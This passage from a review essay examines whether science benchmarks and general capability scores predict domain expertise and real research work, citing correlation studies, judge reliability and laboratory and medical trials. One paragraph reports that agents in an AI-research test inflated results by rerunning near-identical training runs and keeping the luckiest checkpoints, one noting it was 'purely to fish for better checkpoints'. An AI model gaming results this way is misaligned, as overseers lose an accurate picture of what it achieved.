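Such questions require a derivation, but they are still exam questions. The exam papers and solutions are public, so Lama and colleagues cannot rule out contamination. Evidence from a similar contest suggests high scores do not come mainly from memory. Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, tested five models on international astronomy exams from 2022 to 2025. The models' training data ended before the 2025 exam, yet their scores on it were close to their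 averages over all four years.

Olympiad problems also differ from research because someone has already chosen the assumptions and made sure that a solution exists. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI commissioned new olympiad-style questions from former medallists and research tasks from working scientists. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. The scoring rules account for some of the gap, because a research answer received credit only if it earned at least seven of ten rubric points. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but the comparison is a reason not to treat olympiad scores as a measure of research ability.

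### Specialised models against general ones

AstroSage 70B, an astronomy model, scored only 0.33 on the text-only olympiad questions, less than half the score of the leading general models. It had done much better on multiple choice. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) describe making AstroSage by training Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, on about 250,000 research papers and other material. They tested it on 3,846 multiple-choice questions from review articles excluded from its training.

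| Model | Multiple choice | Olympiad free response, text only |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5% | 26% |

AstroSage beat GPT-OSS 120B on the first test and lost to it by more than 30 points on the second. The likely reason, according to De Haan and colleagues, is that their multiple-choice questions mainly test recall. Training on a quarter of a million papers helps a model recall facts about astronomy, but it does not necessarily teach the model to complete a long derivation.

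The comparison has some weaknesses. Lama and colleagues used a later release of AstroSage. The original release reasons step by step only when a user turns this on, and the olympiad prompt asked for "essential reasoning only", which may have lowered AstroSage's scores. AstroSage was also built on an older and weaker general model than its rivals. The fairest comparison is with Llama 3.1 70B, which AstroSage beat by about seven points on both tests, but a lead of that size on 204 questions could be due to chance.

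Specialized training also helped in fusion, but not enough to match a general model. Prospero was trained on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on about a million questions with worked reasoning, 180,000 of them on fusion physics. It scored 10.7 points higher than its base model but nearly 29 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5. Its score rose from 32.3 to 51.7 on qualitative questions but only from 18.8 to 23.2 on numerical ones, so it improved more in knowledge and explanation than in calculation.

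Prospero also did worse than the base model on 53 of the 250 questions, including some on basic physics. One is how often the particles of a gas, all moving at speed v in random directions, strike a wall. With N particles per unit volume, the rate per unit area is Nv/4. The base model gave this answer in two of its three attempts. Prospero gave it in one attempt, after trying several other fractions, and answered Nv/π and Nv/2 in the other two. Another question concerns a shell driven inward as its surface burns away, like a rocket burning fuel. The base model derived the correct logarithmic formula in two attempts, but Prospero's answer lacked the logarithm in every attempt.

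Radha and colleagues advise laboratories to test existing models, with and without retrieval, before paying for this kind of training. Their study can't separate the effects of reading papers and practising on questions, so the practice alone might have produced most of the gain. Laboratories may still have good reasons to use a specialised open model, because they can run it on their own computers and keep confidential data in house.

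### How marking goes wrong

The astronomy results suggest that marking free responses by their similarity to the reference answer is unreliable, though it is easy to do. Lama and colleagues compared several measures of similarity with correctness, as judged by GPT-5. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, had a correlation of 0.68 with correctness. BLEU, which counts short runs of words that match the official solution, had a correlation of −0.60, so models with higher BLEU scores tended to be wrong more often. Llama 3.1 8B got almost nothing right (0.02), yet had a higher BLEU score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.019 against 0.012).

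These correlations appear to be calculated from the average scores of the 14 models. With so few models they are imprecise, and the true value for ROUGE-L could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Even a strong correlation between averages would not mean that ROUGE-L can be used to judge whether a particular answer is right, since one wrong sign can make an answer incorrect while hardly changing its wording.

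Model judges can assess meaning, but they don't always agree. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the answers of five models, its marks matched GPT-5's on 61% to 88% of answers, depending on which model had answered. GPT-5 scored the general model GPT-OSS 20B level with AstroSage, at 0.33 each, while Claude scored it well ahead, at 0.49 to 0.36. No astronomer determined which judge was right. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B scored higher than the other three models under both judges.

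In the fusion study, pairs of judges agreed on 60% to 76% of rubric points and on 82% to 88% of critical errors. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, also graded their own answers. All three judges still ranked the same three models highest in the same order, and GPT-5.4 placed itself third.

Radha and colleagues checked 30 judgements by hand, three for each of ten questions, and agreed with them all. Ten questions are too few to be very reassuring, because if the judges were wrong on a quarter of all questions, a random sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about 6% of the time.

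A reliable reference answer makes the largest difference. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, studied 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones, whose answers a program can calculate from 45,441 records of real devices. They measured each judge's agreement with the calculated answers by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

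| Judge | With reference answer | With retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Without the reference answers, both Qwen judges ranked the worst of six question-answering systems first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Even with the reference answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of wrong answers. This is another reason to doubt the verbal scores of NuclearQAv2, whose printed code specifies an older and smaller judge.

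Han and colleagues also found that a judge can get the average right while marking individual answers badly. With retrieved material but no reference answers, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, but these errors almost cancelled out in the average.

The fusion and astronomy judges did have reference answers, which protects those studies from the worst of these failures. But the solar-cell questions have answers that a program can calculate, whereas an explanation can be right in many ways. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on marking explanations. Its 756 questions cover laboratory work in chemistry and materials science, and each has a rubric that describes answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. On about a fifth of Claude Opus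 4.7's answers, the average mark of two model judges agreed closely with the average of two experts (a weighted κ of 0.92). The experts agreed with each other less closely (0.75), though the gap is partly because averaging smooths out individual differences. With a detailed enough rubric, models can mark practical judgements about as reliably as a specialist can.

### What an expert would score

Radha and colleagues warn that answers to their questions "do not imply domain expertise". The 250 questions cover a small part of the field and favour established knowledge over unsettled matters. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because critical errors in most numerical answers are a good reason to check every calculation. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 69.2 is harder to judge because the study did not test fusion physicists, or any other people, on the same questions. The astronomy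 study has no human scores for comparison either.

*FrontierScience* has no human scores either. Pinheiro and colleagues provide scores from students. Two experienced olympiad coaches marked the models' papers by the official rules. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 85% on the theory exams and ranked first or second among 200 to 300 contestants every year. The median contestant in 2025 scored about 20%. Yet the models lost more theory marks to conceptual errors than to any other kind, and GPT-5 sometimes wrote equations that broke the basic rules of spherical geometry.

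Li and colleagues come closest to comparing models with experts. They gave 100 of their chemistry questions to five undergraduates and five people at PhD level, all with relevant laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, supplies evidence such as a photograph or a spectrum, and asks what is happening or what to do next. The undergraduates averaged 31.0%, the PhD group 45.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eight models, 43.7%. The model's score was less than one standard deviation (3 points) below the PhD group's average.

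Compared with the human scores, 43.7% does not look like a clear failure. The marking is strict, usually counting only the first substantive claim in an answer, and the participants could not look anything up. The fusion benchmark is also demanding, so a fusion physicist working from memory might score well below 100 on it.

The model and the chemists may have reached their similar scores in different ways. When Li and colleagues replaced the pictures with ones from other questions, Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 22.7%, about half its normal result. It could apparently earn those marks from the written description and general laboratory knowledge. The chemists saw only the correct pictures, so nobody knows how many marks they could have earned without them.

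## Whether general scores rank models correctly for a narrow field

Questions that reward recall, options that leak clues and wrong answer keys all make a general benchmark a weaker measure of understanding, but it can still rank models correctly. If the models that remember the most trivia also understand the most fusion physics, a laboratory can use trivia scores to choose a good model, just as an employer can use Cronbach and Meehl's block test.

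Results from specialised models give the objection some support. General models beat AstroSage on the open-ended astronomy problems that Lama and colleagues collected. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, four models trained for science averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The specialised models may have scored lower because their developers built them on weaker general models, as AstroSage's did, but that would still mean general ability mattered more than specialised training.

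The objection depends on how closely the general ranking agrees with the ranking in a narrow field, and for which models.

### Five models and two tests

Suppose five models take a general test and a fusion test, with the invented scores below. The last two columns combine how far each model scored above or below the average on each test (70 for the general test and 50 for fusion). One column adds the two differences, and the other subtracts the fusion difference from the general one.

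| Model | General score | Fusion score | General rank | Fusion rank | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 1 | 2 | +30 | +10 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 2 | 1 | +30 | −10 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 4 | 4 | −20 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 5 | 5 | −40 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

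ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Only A and B change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. With these two tests, the first component is the "sum" column, which accounts for 95% of the variation, and the second is the "gap" column, which accounts for the other 5%. The two best models, A and B, tie on the first component, which an analyst might reasonably call general ability, so they differ only on the second.

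The correlation also depends on which models are included. Without D and E, ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and with only A and B it is −1, although no score has changed. The two weak models, D and E, had raised the correlation because both tests easily separated them from the rest.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how models perform in the languages of the European Union, compares its ranking of only five models with their ranking on GPQA Diamond. It uses Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.40, so the tests agreed on seven of the ten pairs. Two unrelated tests would agree at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the study treats the figure as descriptive.

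### One ability behind many scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (its text also gives the number as 15). Each pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common, and the median correlation was 0.73. If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order.

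Whether two benchmarks covered the same subject made surprisingly little difference to how closely their scores correlated. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed group, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding. However, none of the four categories is a narrow science, and a test of fusion knowledge could correlate less strongly with these benchmarks than they do with one another.

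Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. That share may be somewhat too high, because Epoch filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. A second component, only borderline significant, separates models that are good at long computer tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

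Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the model's score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, although each model had only one number to describe it. The errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

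Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improved it would improve the model at everything, including reactor physics. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to satisfy their customers. A field with few customers could then fall behind while scores on every famous benchmark improved.

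Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to see whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, such as a narrow science, follow the general component.

### Release date and model size

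Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on how far apart the models' release dates are. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Another, a reading test based on fiction, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may differ in how they rank models released so close together.

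*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores of 19 models over time, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore still tended to score above it on the others.

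Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of specialisation, but the arithmetic alone would produce it. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by low scores on others. Five such scores with equal spread have an average correlation of −0.25 even without specialisation.

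Model size could also be the common cause. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but a moderate correlation remains among models of similar size.

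Kearns's broader claim, that the dominant ability is a proxy for size, is less secure. A conventional analysis attributed 72% of the shared variation to one ability. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns had changed two things at once, adding model size and replacing a straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. With the S-shaped relation alone, the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have divided the dominant ability.

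Separating size from ability did not clearly improve prediction either. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

A laboratory choosing a model may not need to know why the scores agree. If larger models understand more fusion physics, a general score that mostly reflects size is still useful for telling a large model from a small one, but much less useful when all the candidates are large.

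### Narrow subjects in a wide range of models

Researchers can use MMLU to check how well general ability predicts results in individual subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to questions in 56 subjects. Correlations between models' scores in pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

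They also compared how models ranked on estimated general ability with how they ranked in each subject. The rank correlation was 0.99 for astronomy, 0.96 for college chemistry and electrical engineering, and 0.93 for college physics, but only 0.44 for college mathematics. Nuclear engineering and plasma physics rely heavily on calculation, so model rankings in those fields may differ from the general ranking more than rankings in descriptive subjects do.

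The data also support the claim that a test with many poor questions can rank models correctly. Xie and colleagues estimated that on 19.6% of the questions, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to answer correctly. These questions were especially common in virology and college chemistry, two of the subjects in which Gema and colleagues had found many errors. A method that ignored these questions produced almost the same ranking as the plain average score (a rank correlation of 0.958), and the two top-20 lists shared 19 models.

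However, the high correlations come from an unusually varied group of models, with between 1 billion and 238 billion parameters. About 98% were versions that members of the public had made from a small number of base models. The estimation method also pulls each subject's ranking towards the general one, which raises the agreement. The median of 0.916 avoids this effect because it uses raw scores. But even raw scores from such a wide range of models are weak evidence of how well a general test would rank ten leading models.

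### Ten models on eleven narrow tests

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciCustom*, ranked ten such models on six branches of chemistry and five health subjects. For chemistry, they treated the models' ranking on questions from ChemBench, a benchmark made by experts, as correct and checked how well other benchmarks reproduced it. One of these was their own system, SciCustom, which sorts about two million existing scientific questions and answers by topic, selects up to 100 that fit a user's request, and turns them into multiple-choice questions.

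The table gives the rank correlation of each benchmark with the ChemBench ranking:

| Branch | ChemBench questions | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MedQA | SciCustom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 429 | 0.72 | −0.48 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| Physical | 165 | 0.21 | −0.42 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Analytical | 152 | 0.61 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Inorganic | 92 | 0.52 | −0.69 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Materials | 84 | 0.21 | −0.78 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
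| Technical (industrial) | 40 | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level chemistry, yet its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to their ranking in technical chemistry. SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, tended to rank the models in the wrong order in all six branches. Gu and colleagues conclude that neither broad scientific reasoning nor skill at following instructions reliably predicts proficiency in a specialised area.

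Ten models are too few to support such a firm conclusion. With ten models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. GPQA's correlation reaches that threshold only for organic chemistry. The measured correlation for technical chemistry is 0.03, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65. For organic chemistry, the measured correlation is 0.72 and the plausible range is about 0.15 to 0.93. These ranges overlap so much that GPQA may predict performance in both branches equally well.

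Gu and colleagues tested seven alternatives to SciCustom on eleven subjects, which gives 77 correlations. About four of those would pass the threshold by chance if none of the alternatives had any predictive value. One that did pass looks suspicious, because medical knowledge is unlikely to be a better guide to industrial chemistry than chemistry knowledge is. MedQA, a medical exam, had a correlation of 0.72 with the technical chemistry ranking, compared with 0.31 for the chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro.

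The reference ranking for technical chemistry is based on only 40 questions. A model that answers 70% of them correctly has a standard error of about seven percentage points, enough to reorder models that are a few points apart. However, SciCustom matched this ranking with a correlation of 0.86, which would be unlikely if the order were mostly noise. The true correlation could still be about 0.5.

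### How close the ten models are

The ten models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Mistral Large and two versions of Qwen3. All are large general models from 2024 and 2025, and several ran in versions that do not reason at length before answering. They differ in ability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65, although the chat version that Gu and colleagues tested probably scores lower. But none is as small as the models with a few billion parameters that make up much of the MMLU data.

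The health subjects show how different the results can be for a wide and a narrow group of models. In both studies the questions come from MMLU or MMLU-Pro:

| Subject | General ability, 4,272 models (Xie and colleagues) | GPQA Diamond, ten models (Gu and colleagues) | MedQA, ten models (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.98 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Human aging | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.62 |
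| Medical genetics | 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.35 |
| Anatomy | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Nutrition | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Xie and colleagues estimated general ability from MMLU itself, while GPQA and MedQA are separate tests. Some of the contrast must come from this difference and some from chance, since none of the ten-model figures reaches 0.65. The narrower range of ability probably explains much of the rest, as it did when D and E dropped out of the five-model example.

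A narrow range may also help to explain the negative correlations for SimpleQA. A model can rank among the leaders by storing many facts or by reasoning well, so among models that are about equally good overall, those with better recall will tend to be weaker reasoners. Three of the six negative correlations pass the threshold, so the effect may be real. But the six are not independent evidence, because they all use the same SimpleQA ranking of the same ten models.

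### What counts as the true ranking

For the health subjects, the "ground truth" consists of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice benchmark. A low correlation there means two general question sets rank ten models differently. It does not show that a general benchmark fails to predict medical expertise, since the comparison included no test of medical expertise. The sets are also small, with 46 to 179 questions each.

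Materials science was the branch of chemistry where SciCustom did worst, so Gu and colleagues ran the ten models on MatSci-NLP, a second expert-made benchmark with 9,466 questions about materials. Its ranking correlated with ChemBench's at only 0.31, hardly better than GPQA's 0.21. Gu and colleagues suggest that materials science is so broad that the two expert tests cover different knowledge or different kinds of reasoning. ChemBench's 84 materials questions may also be too few to rank close models reliably. Either way, the expert tests don't agree closely enough to establish whether a general benchmark ranks the models correctly in this field.

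Three master's students checked 50 of SciCustom's chemistry questions and judged 92% to be correct but only 70% to be relevant to the branch they were meant to test. SciCustom still reproduced the ChemBench ranking better than the established benchmarks did in all six branches. A test can apparently rank models well even when three in ten of its questions miss the subject, if the rest are close enough to it. The method's design may partly explain the match, because Gu and colleagues compared several versions of it against the same reference rankings.

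### Ordering distant models, choosing between close ones, certifying competence

How far a buyer can rely on a general score depends on the size of the gap between the models. Suppose that general scores and scores in a narrow field both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation r. If one model leads another by δ standard deviations on the general test, the chance that it is also better in the field is

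Φ(rδ / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With r at 0.75, close to Epoch's median, the results are:

| Lead on the general test | Chance of also being better in the field |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation | 79% |
| ¼ of a standard deviation | 58% |

The evidence supports using general scores to rank models that are far apart. Benchmarks still agree after researchers control for release date or model size, and the agreement extends to most of MMLU's subjects. The NuclearQAv2 results are consistent with this, since GPT-5.2 scored far higher on the short-answer questions than the much smaller Llama 3 8B. A laboratory can reasonably start with a general index when cutting a list of fifty models to five. If abilities in different fields are separate, the risk of a wrong ranking is greatest in a field that developers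 have neglected.

General scores are less useful for choosing between the last five. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. The 17 well-known models they list have a standard deviation of about 0.36 units, so the first and tenth were only about half a standard deviation apart. The formula above gives the first about a two-in-three chance of being better than the tenth in a given field, and for models next to each other in the ranking, the general score would be little better than chance.

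Even the general ranking of close models is uncertain. In Epoch AI's index, the 90% confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 (145.3 to 148.5) overlap. Differences the index leaves out, such as Claude's strength in coding, could easily matter more to a physicist than a two-point difference between the averages. SciCustom's sample is too small to prove that general benchmarks rank models incorrectly for a narrow field. But neither it nor the larger studies provide evidence that they rank them correctly, so a laboratory has to compare the top candidates on questions from its own field.

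A rank correlation, however high, does not show that any model is competent. If every fusion score in the five-model example fell by half, the rank correlation would still be 0.9, but the best model would score 35 instead of 70. On the real fusion questions that Radha and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 5 came first, yet the judges found critical errors in most of its numerical answers.

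## Whether question-answering scores predict scientific work

A benchmark ranking is useful to a laboratory only if models with higher scores do the laboratory's work better. None of the nuclear, fusion or astronomy tests compared its scores with later results in a laboratory or control room, so evidence on whether scores predict such results has to come from other fields, chiefly biology, medicine, AI research and mathematics.

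### What a study of predictive validity needs

To test whether question-answering scores predict scientific work, a study should record an outcome outside the test, such as a finished experiment or a correct decision about treatment. Comparing scores with those on a second question set isn't enough, because the two can agree when both sets share a weakness, such as leaked answers.

A study also needs a comparison group. Suppose 60% of engineers who use a model find the fault in a pump within a day. That is a large improvement if only 20% find it without the model, but no improvement if 60% do.

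Small studies can easily miss real effects. A study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%.

Even a large trial with a good comparison group may not measure how well scores predict outcomes, because that requires several models with different scores. If all the models tested have similarly high scores, the trial can show that a high score did not guarantee success, but not whether a lower-scoring model would have done worse.

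### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks in a real laboratory. Seventy-six had only the internet, while 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

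The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks. One was the Virology Capabilities Test. Its makers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The table compares the results with two earlier expectations and also shows the results for cell culture, the core task of keeping cells alive and growing.

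| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the core tasks, but with only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25, which is within that interval. They had also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which does not fit the data, since the difference between the groups was probably between −9 and +6 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large absolute gain for novices, but not against a doubling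 of a small chance of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on a group of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. (The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and the accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.) The one exception was a long-form virology benchmark, on which novices with and without models did about equally well. Novices can therefore get useful answers from models, at least when someone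 has already written the question.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why good answers did not lead to finished laboratory work. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the skill is also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a task that required choosing materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones, so participants who used them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

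### Knowing the answer and getting it to the user

The biology trial can't separate what the models didn't know from what the participants failed to get out of them, because a model can't carry out laboratory work alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) could separate the two. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms and asked them to name relevant medical conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or health websites.

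The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions, so they could see where the correct answers were lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

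The first loss occurred largely because participants left out relevant information. They gave only part of it in the opening message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second loss occurred because participants struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

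The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that gave a long list had more chances than a participant who named one or two. Only one course of action was right in each case. The models alone chose it 56.3% of the time, and the participants who used them chose it at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Even with all the information, the models chose wrongly in nearly half of the cases, so their own errors were a large part of the problem here.

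Bean and colleagues tested whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score with how well its users did on each of the ten cases. The two were largely uncorrelated, and several times a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because the number of questions per case ranged from 6 to 40. Three models are also too few to establish whether, across a wide range of models, those with better exam scores would help users more.

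Medical schools have a similar problem with students, and increasingly use practical exams in which students deal with a patient as well as answer questions. *MedQA-CS* (2024) adapted one of these exams for models, which scored significantly lower on it than on multiple-choice tests. But a simulated patient may not behave like a real one. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model told to act as a patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different cases than people did.

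These models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A fusion physicist also knows which details matter and can spot many wrong answers, so the losses should be smaller among specialists than among the public. But the losses may not disappear. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

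### Inventing a training method

Agents are models that plan and carry out work with tools, so testing them removes the human user as a source of failure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to do a whole research project. The task was to invent a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. For comparison, Epoch used a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper about that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

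GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

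Exam-style scores would not have suggested this result, since both models had correctly answered more than three-quarters of the valid physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Physics questions are only an indirect guide to AI research, but lack of knowledge of the field does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the human method and still fell short of its published results.

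The comparison with people was demanding because researchers publish the methods that work, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found one as good. The test also used a single method, so it is a case study and not an estimate of how often models can invent something. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

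Results also depend on the kind of research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, so they had a clear number to improve. Fable 5 was among the best and did far better than most other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method. A single score for "AI research" would not distinguish the ability to tune known methods from the ability to invent new ones.

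Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. A month later, Epoch repeated the test with the two models that led its general capabilities index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

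### A proof of an open conjecture

Question sets can also make models look less capable than they are. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of quantum computing. PSI used its own research system, which ran on a non-public version of Anthropic's general model Claude.

The conjecture is about polynomials that take a string of bits (0s and 1s) and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all possible strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

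f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

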